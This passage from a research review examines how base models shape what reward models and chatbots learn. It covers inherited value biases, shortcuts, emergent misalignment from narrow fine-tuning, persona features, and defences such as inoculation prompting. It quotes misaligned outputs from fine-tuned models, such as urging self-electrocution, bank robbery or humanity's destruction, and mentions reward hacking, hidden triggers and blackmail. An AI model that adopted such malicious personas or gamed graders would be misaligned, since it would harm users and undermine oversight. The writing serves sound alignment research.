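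To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train several architectures on the same images, with several seeds for each. The closest comparison is the CoinRun experiment by Shah and colleagues, who averaged their results over 10 seeds. They used a different network and algorithm from the original experiment, but their agents learned the same wrong goal from the same kind of levels, and more varied levels again corrected it. This suggests that data matter more than architecture in that game, although both networks were convolutional. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, still lists as an open question how far data, architecture and random starting weights each affect behaviour in new situations.

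The question may not have a single answer, because whether an architecture has a helpful bias can depend on the training data, as Benoit and colleagues found with image classifiers.

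## How much a reward model takes from its base model

Reward models for chatbots also have a training history, because they start out as language models pretrained on text. If early training has lasting effects in them, as it did in the maze agents, two reward models built on different base models could give different estimates of what people value, even after learning from the same raters.

### Scoring every one-word answer

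*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method called exhaustive token search. A token is a word or part of a word, and every language model has a fixed vocabulary of them, about 128,000 for Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for Google's Gemma 2. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Sorting the scores ranks every possible one-token answer, so the researchers didn't have to guess beforehand which answers would be interesting.

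They did this for ten of the best open reward models on the public benchmark RewardBench. The choice of base model accounted for over a quarter of the variation in how the rankings differed. One developer had trained two of the models on the same comparisons, but the one built on Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the one built on Llama to variants of "Freedom".

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They used ten leading reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and looked at how the models ranked words from two lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The first covers agency, which concerns a person's own goals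 ("success", "freedom"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). The second covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

When the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when the question was about the worst thing, as they should if the rankings reflect something like approval. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread around them) of 0.40 to 0.43. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random draw from the higher group would rank above one from the lower group about 61% of the time at a d of 0.4.

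Llama-based reward models favour agency words only relative to Gemma-based ones. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models, compared with 5 communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models.

Results for the second list were harder to interpret. Compared with Llama-based models, Gemma-based ones ranked care words higher as the best thing and lower as the worst thing. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity words, the family that ranked them higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing. A model that ranks authority words highly under both questions may simply be scoring them as plausible answers.

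### The same difference in the base models

To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words as answers before the models are turned into reward models. Llama again ranked agency words higher than Gemma did for the best thing, and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern was the same in the instruction-tuned and pretrained-only versions.

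They also used the mathematics of RLHF to compare the base models over every token the two vocabularies share. In its standard form, RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Working backwards, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. Very unlikely tokens can dominate this measure, so the researchers weighted it:

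score = ½ × (p + q) × log(q / p),

where p is the first model's probability for the token and q the second's. If "Freedom" goes from 5% to 30%, its score is about 0.31. A piece of code that goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a larger ratio, but its score is almost zero.

With Gemma 2 2B as the first model and Llama 3.2 3B as the second, "Freedom" scored highest of about 85,500 tokens, and only a formatting mark scored lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size.

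### Training on identical comparisons

Public reward models are trained in many different ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, used the same comparisons and settings for both, and saved a copy every 1,000 steps. In the run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four saved copies, then stabilised about a third of the way through training and never closed. Scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, while scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based one.

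| Base models compared | Comparisons | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Remains, though more data helps |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely overcome |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Remains |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | More than 630,000 | Remains large |

Changing the source of the comparisons made little difference. Alibaba's Qwen, added as an exploratory check, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during the 77,000-comparison run.

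The last row of the table is less informative than its size suggests, because the other team's method, GRM, deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text and may also preserve its biases. The figure of 100,000 comparisons is specific to this experiment. The researchers fixed the random seeds, so the runs don't show how much the gap varies by chance. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and full training might overwrite more of the base model.

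Christian and colleagues leave open how the bias passes from one model to the other. A simplified case shows one way it could happen. Suppose engineers keep the base model's internal states fixed and train only the linear head, starting from weights of zero. The score of a new answer is then

score = sum over training pairs of c × (similarity to the chosen answer − similarity to the rejected answer),

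where c is a positive number that training sets for each pair, and similarity is the product of the two internal states. The raters determine which answer in each pair counts as chosen, but the base model supplies the similarities. Suppose there is one pair, with c equal to 1. In one base model, "Love" has a similarity of 0.9 to the chosen answer and 0.3 to the rejected one, so it scores 0.6. "Freedom" has similarities of 0.7 and 0.4 and scores 0.3. If another base model has these numbers the other way round, the same comparison puts "Freedom" first. Real training changes the internal states too, so this can be only part of the explanation.

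### Whether pretraining is responsible

The controlled runs show that the starting model matters, but they can't show which of its features are responsible, because Llama and Gemma differ in pretraining text, architecture and later tuning. The pattern in the pretrained-only versions suggests that later tuning is not the whole explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of text from that of architecture. That would require pretraining one architecture on different texts, then training reward models on identical comparisons. The ensemble study by Eisenstein and colleagues comes closest. In it, even separate pretraining runs on the same text led to somewhat different reward models.

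Research on language models also suggests that the base model has a strong influence. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned each of two pretrained models on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds for every combination. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as anchoring, and found that models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same fine-tuning data. This design separates the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of the base model, but doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the architecture.

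Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied white lies. In one of their stories, someone thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five and must choose one of eight remarks. The researchers used a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave to being informative, to the listener's feelings and to the impression the speaker makes. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two sets of feedback, using two algorithms for each, and tracked these three weights during training.

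The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Feedback that emphasised truthfulness made both Qwen and Llama more informative, and feedback that emphasised harmlessness made both more considerate of feelings. But Qwen put more weight on information than Llama in every combination, and the two did not converge. This resembles the early narrowing and later stability in the reward models, although these models were chatbots built from only two base models. All the chatbots went through an extra round of fine-tuning on the preferred answers, which Murthy and colleagues think may have reduced the differences.

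In both experiments the comparisons moved the models in the expected direction, then had little further effect. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason, having tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, changed these positions quickly. One set of examples raised a Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, while another left that share almost unchanged and made the model more supportive. Later training on standard comparisons usually had less effect, though with one algorithm support for climate action still rose by 27 points.

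According to Bhatia and colleagues, the chosen and rejected answers in standard datasets express nearly the same values, so the comparisons contain little information about which values to prefer. When the researchers built comparisons with a clear difference in values, training on them did change the models' positions. The gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models may therefore persist because raters have rarely had to choose between something like love and something like freedom. If so, what the comparisons contrast matters more than how many there are. The same results are a reason to be cautious about blaming pretraining, since two copies of the same base model took different positions after different fine-tuning.

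It is also unclear how much the one-word rankings matter in practice. A reward model could score "Love" above "Freedom" and still give a sensible score to a long answer about changing careers. In their earlier paper, Christian and colleagues used an optimisation method to search for high-scoring answers of several tokens and saw similar patterns, but such answers are still far from ordinary conversation. The claim that the bias reaches chatbots rests on which words score highest, not on tests of chatbots trained with these rewards.

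### Shortcuts in the comparisons

Reward models can also learn the wrong feature without a base model. Tien, He and colleagues showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They generated about 52,000 comparisons from a known reward, learned a new reward from those comparisons, and trained robots to maximise the learned reward.

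| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly every recorded movement brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The learned reward relied on the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, which became negative once the spoon had passed the mouth, so the robot earned more by moving the spoon behind the patient's head. The learned reward gave this behaviour 277 points on average, against 124 for feeding the patient properly. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles, greatly improved the reaching robot, but someone had to know which inputs were irrelevant.

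Chatbot reward models have comparable shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and people and four reward models then chose between the versions. Two of the reward models were built on Gemma and two on Llama, and all four were trained on the same dataset. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those testing jargon and vagueness.

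The reward models picked the flattering version no more often than people did, but they disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs, so they were often wrong about which flattering answers people would accept. Chatbots acting as judges picked the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Some of these errors can be traced to the training data. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. This small advantage may have another cause, such as experts using more jargon and also being right more often. The reward models learned from it a much stronger preference for jargon than people showed when only the jargon changed.

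### Training against named shortcuts

Further training on comparisons that target such errors can correct them. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, added the fault to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models hadn't been choosing answers with lists or flattery too often before, so penalising these features made the models avoid them too much.

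Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, change the training objective instead. Their method, PRISM, starts from the idea that some changes to an answer, such as padding it out, should leave its reward unchanged. Leaving out the averaging over pairs, the loss is

loss = −log σ(reward of chosen − reward of rejected − λ₁ × K) + λ₂ × R.

Here σ(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), as in the Bradley-Terry formula. K is between 0 and 1 and is highest when the two answers match on every listed shortcut. Subtracting it makes a matched pair need a wider gap in reward to reach the same loss, so training gives slightly more weight to choices that a shortcut can't explain. R is a penalty that adds up the squared correlations between the rewards and each shortcut across a batch of answers. In the experiments λ₁ never went above 0.1, which increases the weight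 of a matched pair by at most about 11%, so most of the effect probably comes from R.

On a separate benchmark, the PRISM model's rewards had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery, while an ordinary reward model's rewards correlated strongly with length. The PRISM model's overall scores were also slightly higher than those of competing models (87.8 on RewardBench, against 87.0 for the next best), but those models were trained on different data, so the lead may not come from the method.

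PRISM handles several shortcuts at once, but the designer still has to list them and supply a way to measure each. A program counts the characters in an answer, and GPT-4o rates its flattery from 0 to 10. Ye and colleagues also penalise correlation between reward and ratings of creativity and helpfulness, although raters presumably want helpful answers. Even for length, zero correlation is the right target only if longer answers are no better on average. The designer's list of shortcuts is therefore a partial basis for generalising.

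### Telling the two kinds of error apart

If reward models trained on the same comparisons with the same settings still differ, the difference must come from the base model or from chance. The gap between agency and communion is such a difference, and it appears across whole model families, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can identify an error that comes from the comparisons by keeping the base model and changing the data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did when they added pairs that reduced the preference for jargon.

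Many errors are harder to trace to a source. Raters in the training data favoured vague answers no more than people in the test did, yet the reward models preferred them far more often. The preference might come from pretraining, or from some other feature that vague answers share with good ones. The main results average over the Gemma-based and Llama-based models, so they don't help decide between these explanations. In their earlier paper, Christian and colleagues found that reward models gave very low scores to words for some groups of people, including "Jews" and "Black people". They suspect that training on comparisons meant to discourage harmful answers caused this. Raters may have seen such words mostly in hateful answers, which they rejected, but associations in the pretraining text could have the same effect.

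An error can also depend on both the comparison data and the base model. In the example where the correct answers were long and the wrong ones short, the data allowed the learner to rely on length, and the scale of its internal features determined how much it did. Better comparisons can fix such an error even though the base model contributed to it.

Correcting an inherited value also requires knowing what the right value is. For length, researchers can show people a padded answer next to a concise one and ask which they prefer. The difference between Llama-based and Gemma-based models shows that they can't both match the same group of people, but it doesn't show which is closer, or whether either is close. Engineers could add agency words to PRISM's list of shortcuts and remove their correlation with reward, but that would be correct only for people who don't care about agency either way.

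## Why narrow training changes a language model broadly

Researchers can investigate which concepts a language model generalises through by training it on a single narrow task and seeing what else changes. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, to write code with security holes. The model then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their study in January 2026.

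### From insecure code to robbing a bank

The original training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with vulnerable code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trained model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that it doesn't depend on code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each question. The researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and gave them 44 unrelated prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned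 only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

Every set of wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy trained on wrong advice about car maintenance began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. The correct answers were to the same questions, so neither the subject nor fine-tuning in itself can explain the difference.

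In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They trained copies on 5,400 examples of good or subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. On eight open-ended questions, the copies trained on harmful advice gave coherent but misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.5% for those trained on good advice.

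Narrow training can misalign a model even when only some of the training data is bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers, or 75% of the code answers, were subtly wrong.

Individual examples need not be harmful either. In December 2025, Betley and other colleagues described a related effect they call weird generalization, in which a narrow behaviour in the training data leads to a much broader one. Domingues and colleagues mention training data made up of innocuous facts that together imply a particular persona. Details about someone's childhood and taste in music, for instance, may together point to a notorious person, but a filter that checks each example separately would find nothing to remove because each detail is harmless by itself.

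Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers, and the model became broadly misaligned. A single score contains far less information than a written answer, so they take the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Why the broad rule can be cheaper

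Bad medical answers fit both the rule "give harmful medical advice" and the broader rule "give harmful advice". The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that the model already has a feature for some broad trait, such as malice, and strengthening it reduces the training loss more efficiently than learning a rule for one field.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026). According to Puri and Prakash's summary of the study in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), training can find a narrow solution with the help of KL regularisation, which penalises the model for departing from its original predictions. Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution was more efficient than the narrow one, meaning that it had a lower loss at the same parameter norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights.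 The general solution was also more stable when they disturbed both.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how efficiency could make a trait spread. Suppose the model has a general feature for harmful advice and a weaker one for harmful medical advice, and let

log odds of a harmful answer = −4 + 2a + b × (1 for a medical question, 0 for any other).

Training on medical questions starts with a and b at zero. Each step of gradient descent changes a twice as much as b, because a has twice the effect on the answer. When b reaches 1, a is 2, and the log odds have risen by 5 on medical questions and by 4 on all others. The chance of a harmful answer rises from about 2% to 73% on medical questions, and to 50% on questions outside the training data. If the narrow feature were the stronger one, with the 2 in front of b instead of a, the chance on other questions would be about 5% after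 the same rise on medical questions.

The model's behaviour in new cases depends on the relative strength of the two features, as in the example where correct answers were long and wrong ones were short.

Ordinary changes to training may not be enough to avoid the general solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but did less damage elsewhere. On tests with 200 or more questions, the largest difference in damage between two such runs was about 4 points out of 100. They tried this with only one model and one dataset, and other changes might work better.

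### Characters learned from text

To identify the broad trait, which the efficiency argument leaves unspecified, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This tool splits a model's internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data and looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers.

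The researchers picked the ten features, out of 2.1 million, that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest of these activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". When they added its direction to the internal state of the original GPT-4o, the model gave misaligned answers. Subtracting it from the internal state of the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. Several of the other features activate on sarcasm and satire, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

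Wang and colleagues propose that the model learns many characters during pretraining, some of them malicious. Strengthening a malicious character lowers the loss by making the wrong answers in the training data more likely, but it also brings in the rest of that character's behaviour. This would explain why narrow training leads to coherent and lasting changes instead of scattered errors, which *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as the central puzzle. More direct evidence comes from the reasoning models, which, after training that rewarded bad answers, sometimes referred in their written reasoning to a persona such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy".

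Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. Strengthening a single feature in one Gemma model made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Features picked at random from those that fine-tuning had strengthened almost never had this effect.

The researchers then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features. The top results included descriptions of villains, stories about domination and coercion, and sarcastic commentary. The developers have not published the models' training data, so the researchers used pages from an open collection. The search therefore shows only what kind of text could have produced the features.

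If the models had learned these characters from such pages, training on more of the pages might bring the characters out. When Vetter and colleagues turned the pages into answers while keeping the human wording, at most 4.6% of the trained models' replies were misaligned, and in that case 32% were incoherent. Training on a second set of questions and answers, which a language model wrote starting from the same pages, raised misalignment to 10.4% in one Gemma model, with fewer than 10% of replies incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random pages instead, misalignment was 4.0%. Both the content and the form of the training data therefore matter. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the role of assistant, and that training on answers in an assistant's style does this more efficiently than training on web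 pages.

Loss of safety training, which would let a model's older behaviour return, is an alternative to the persona account but can't fully explain the effects of narrow training. Wang and colleagues also used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. It was not broadly misaligned at first, but training on wrong answers made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

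### Which questions go wrong

Even a badly misaligned model answers many questions normally. Zhang and colleagues examined whether a model's internal state before narrow fine-tuning could predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. They recorded this state as the model read each question and measured how strongly it pointed in each of 150 random directions. They used these measurements in a regression to predict how harmless the answers would be after fine-tuning.

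The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores on questions the regression had not seen. Recordings from the base model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, worked about as well as those from the instruction-tuned model. Some of this may reflect differences between the questions, since a request for quick money tends to get worse answers than a request for a recipe. But the result fits the view that features the model had before fine-tuning help determine where the new behaviour spreads.

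Zhang and colleagues also found that the more a test question's internal state overlapped with the states that the training questions produced, the more similarly fine-tuning changed the two. In the middle of the network, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. So the training examples seem to affect other questions according to a similarity that the model had already learned, as with the coloured shapes in Brown and Young's mazes.

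The fine-tuning data matter as well. Zhang and colleagues found that narrow datasets don't all worsen a model's answers to the same questions, as they would if the earlier model determined everything. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, while those trained on wrong advice were more likely to give users harmful advice.

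### Reward models trained on 1,000 comparisons

Puri and Prakash looked for the same effect in reward models, where it matters most directly for preference learning. They took two leading open reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of answers about either medicine or personal finance. In each pair, the harmful answer was labelled as better. In one example, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The sound answer is that a doctor should see the child that day, and the harmful one is that there is usually no need to hurry.

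They also trained the underlying language models on the same data, using either supervised fine-tuning on only the harmful answers or direct preference optimisation (DPO) on both answers in each pair. DPO trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The test used 799 new pairs from eight fields. A different AI model wrote these pairs so that recognising the style of the training answers would not help.

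| Model | Favours the harmful answer before training | After medical pairs | After financial pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama reward model | 0% | 87.6% | 97.6% |
| Llama, supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 54.2% | 56.1% |
| Llama, DPO | 24.8% | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Qwen reward model | 0% | 91.5% | 95.7% |
| Qwen, supervised fine-tuning | 22.5% | 46.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen, DPO | 22.5% | 30.0% | 30.9% |

The reward models changed most, and Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The comparison is not quite equivalent, because reward models are built to score answers, whereas for the language models the researchers had to use the average probability of each answer's words, which users never see.

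As a control, they trained the reward models on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The Llama reward model then preferred the harmful answer in 9.5% of the test pairs, far below 87.6%. The rate may have stayed above zero because the polite answers were also vaguer and more hedged.

The control also helps to explain how the preference reversed. The linear head's score is

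reward = length of the head × length of the internal state × cosine of the angle between them.

In the original Llama reward model, the two lengths are about 1 and 145. Sound answers lie at an average angle of 77.9° to the head and harmful ones at 92.8°, so they score about 30 and −7. After training on the medical pairs, sound answers score about 0 and harmful ones about 2.6. Politeness training shrank the gap almost as much, from 37 points to 3, but left the sound answers ahead. Narrow training of either kind pushes the scores close together, and the harmful labels then reverse their order. Puri and Prakash have not shown that the scores must move close together before their order can reverse. If they must, the reversal may depend as much on how easily narrow training compresses a reward model's scores as on any general concept of harm.

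The reversal also had limits. On pairs written for the original study's eight open-ended questions, the Llama reward model preferred the harmful answer in 17% of cases after medical training and 37% after financial training. The rate was 69% to 90% for a question about a husband, but at most 3% for one about historical figures. On the safety section of a standard benchmark, the model lost 7 to 11 points of accuracy, but its preferences did not reverse. It seems to have learned to favour harmful advice that sounds plausible, rather than harm in general. Puri and Prakash did not train a chatbot with these rewards, so they can't say how much of the preference it would pick up.

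### Uneven effects and failures to appear

How far narrow training spreads depends heavily on the model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the field of the training data. They measured each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

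shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

If a model deceived in half its answers before training and in three quarters afterwards, the shift is 0.5.

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

Model size doesn't explain the order. The model at the top also lost almost 7 points on tests of ability, so some of its shift may just be lost ability. The model at the bottom has an unusual architecture, and fine-tuning it with low-rank adaptation may not have changed the parts that matter. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't tell how much the results vary by chance.

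Training these models on insecure code, the original dataset, had no measurable effect on the original eight questions, where their average rate of misaligned answers was 0.00. The same training did increase discrimination on the larger test, with a shift of 0.18. Measured rates also depend on which model judges the answers, where the researchers set the threshold and what format they ask for.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in one pretraining run. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction switched repeatedly over the run. The study suggests that the representations behind the effect may suddenly break and recover during pretraining.

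Results from training on text written by people also conflict. Vetter and colleagues could not produce coherent misalignment this way and knew of no earlier case. Zhang and colleagues found coherent misalignment after training on chemistry answers from an online forum. Answers that readers had voted down caused more misalignment than those they had voted up, but both caused some. A feature for malice can't easily explain why upvoted chemistry answers would cause misalignment, though some loss of safety training might.

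Explanations other than personas and forgetting include that the model infers an intention behind the data, and that the training process itself favours broad changes. Domingues and colleagues point out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different models, data and training methods, so nobody has yet tested them against one another.

### Whose concept the model uses

These experiments give some support to the view that pretraining supplies human-like concepts. Nobody trained GPT-4o to link bad car advice with bank robbery. The link came from features it had learned from human text, where the same sort of character might do both. This broad generalisation can also be useful. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail.

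However, people may not use these concepts to judge an adviser. Someone who gets wrong advice from a mechanic usually suspects ignorance or greed, and would be surprised if the mechanic recommended robbing a bank. The model reacts more like a reader responding to a villain in a story. Thousands of wrong answers from one source might make a person suspicious too, but Wang and colleagues did not ask people what else they would expect from such a source. Their results show that the model's concepts come from human text, but not that the model applies them as people would.

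The experiments give stronger support to the view that designers don't control which concept the model uses. Training on Puri and Prakash's labels, which concerned only medicine or only finance, changed the reward models' judgments about law, sport and home repairs. A company might have a good reason to want a model with a narrow rule, such as writing insecure code for training security staff. Ordinary fine-tuning on such code could give the model a broader fault, unless the company's engineers also used one of the methods that limit the spread.

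Both views can be right, because a concept can come from human text without anyone having chosen it for the task. In preference learning, such a concept could spread the raters' mistakes from one field to others. For example, if raters approve medical answers that are reassuring but wrong, the reward model may favour such answers in every field where they can occur.

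## Whether the generalisation can be redirected

Training a chatbot on bad car advice can make it malicious in general, because the examples fit the broad concept of malice as well as the narrow one of bad car advice. Designers could collect examples that separate the two concepts, but several research groups have instead kept the ambiguous examples and tried to change which concept the model learns from them. If this works, people can choose the basis for generalising even when the data don't settle it. The methods differ in how much people must know about the unwanted concept beforehand.

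### Deleting a concept during training

A concept often corresponds to a direction in a language model's internal state, and the state points further in that direction when the concept is more strongly present. Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to make such a direction unavailable during training. As *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it, the designer supplies labelled directions for the unwanted concepts, and the method deletes them from the internal state while the model trains. For a state h and a direction v of length 1, the deletion is

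h′ = h − (h · v) × v.

Training can no longer reduce the loss by relying on that concept, so it has to rely on something else. In the example where correct answers are long and wrong ones are short, deleting length leaves correctness as the only difference. Gradient descent then puts all the weight on correctness, and the learner ranks the short correct answer above the long wrong one, although the training pairs haven't changed. It still does so if the labelled direction is up to about 26 degrees off.

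To delete an unwanted concept from a network, the designer has to know which concept it is and where the network represents it. If correct answers in the data also sound more confident, and nobody has labelled confidence, the learner can rely on confidence instead of correctness. Deleting a concept also removes its legitimate uses. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* therefore proposes finding the concept's direction without labels, from the changes fine-tuning makes to the weights. The method removes only the misleading correlation, so the model can still use what pretraining taught it about the concept.

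### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

In inoculation prompting, the designer adds a short instruction to the training prompts, telling the model to show the unwanted behaviour, and fine-tunes the model on the same answers as before. The designer removes the instruction before releasing the model to users.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths questions whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary training, the model answered even unrelated prompts in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often in capitals. When they included "You always capitalize your responses", it answered in Spanish and almost never in capitals. The training answers were the same in each case, so a single sentence in the training prompts determined which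 feature the model carried over to new prompts.

Tan and colleagues used the same method to reduce emergent misalignment. They trained models on three kinds of narrow data: insecure code, answers that exploit flaws in a grading scheme, and unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced broad misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

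Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. To illustrate how this could work with invented numbers, suppose a model answers in Spanish 1% of the time normally and 95% of the time when told to, and training continues until it does so 99% of the time. Training has to raise the log odds of Spanish by 9.2 without the instruction, but only by about 1.7 with it. If that whole 1.7 rise remains when the instruction is removed, the model answers in Spanish only about 5% of the time.

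Other experiments support this explanation. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention errors in the code didn't prevent misalignment. Tan and colleagues also taught a Qwen model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish, though the same approach worked less well with a character who wrote in capitals.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a case much like the one with correct, long answers. They trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 2 or less. The test data reversed this relation. Telling the model during training that reviews about ambiance have higher scores recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. An instruction naming a different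 concept, such as food, did much worse.

An instruction's wording can matter a great deal. In a test about flattery, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was right became much less effective when the researchers changed "behave" to "respond". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. In four of their five cases, how strongly an instruction did this correlated with how well it inoculated, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no instruction produced the behaviour, so the rule couldn't help.

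Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the designer must know the unwanted behaviour before training. But the designer can describe it fairly vaguely. Tan and colleagues protected a model against a hidden trigger with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token", without identifying the trigger or the examples that contained it. The designer names the concept, and the model's existing understanding of the words determines what the name covers.

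### Steering towards a bad persona

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and others introduced in 2025, apply a similar idea inside the network. According to Lambert, an automated procedure can extract the vector for a trait from nothing more than a description in ordinary language. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe the steps for an "evil" vector:

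1. The model answers a set of questions twice, once under an instruction to be evil and once under an instruction to be helpful.
2. Another model checks the answers, and only questions on which both instructions worked are kept.
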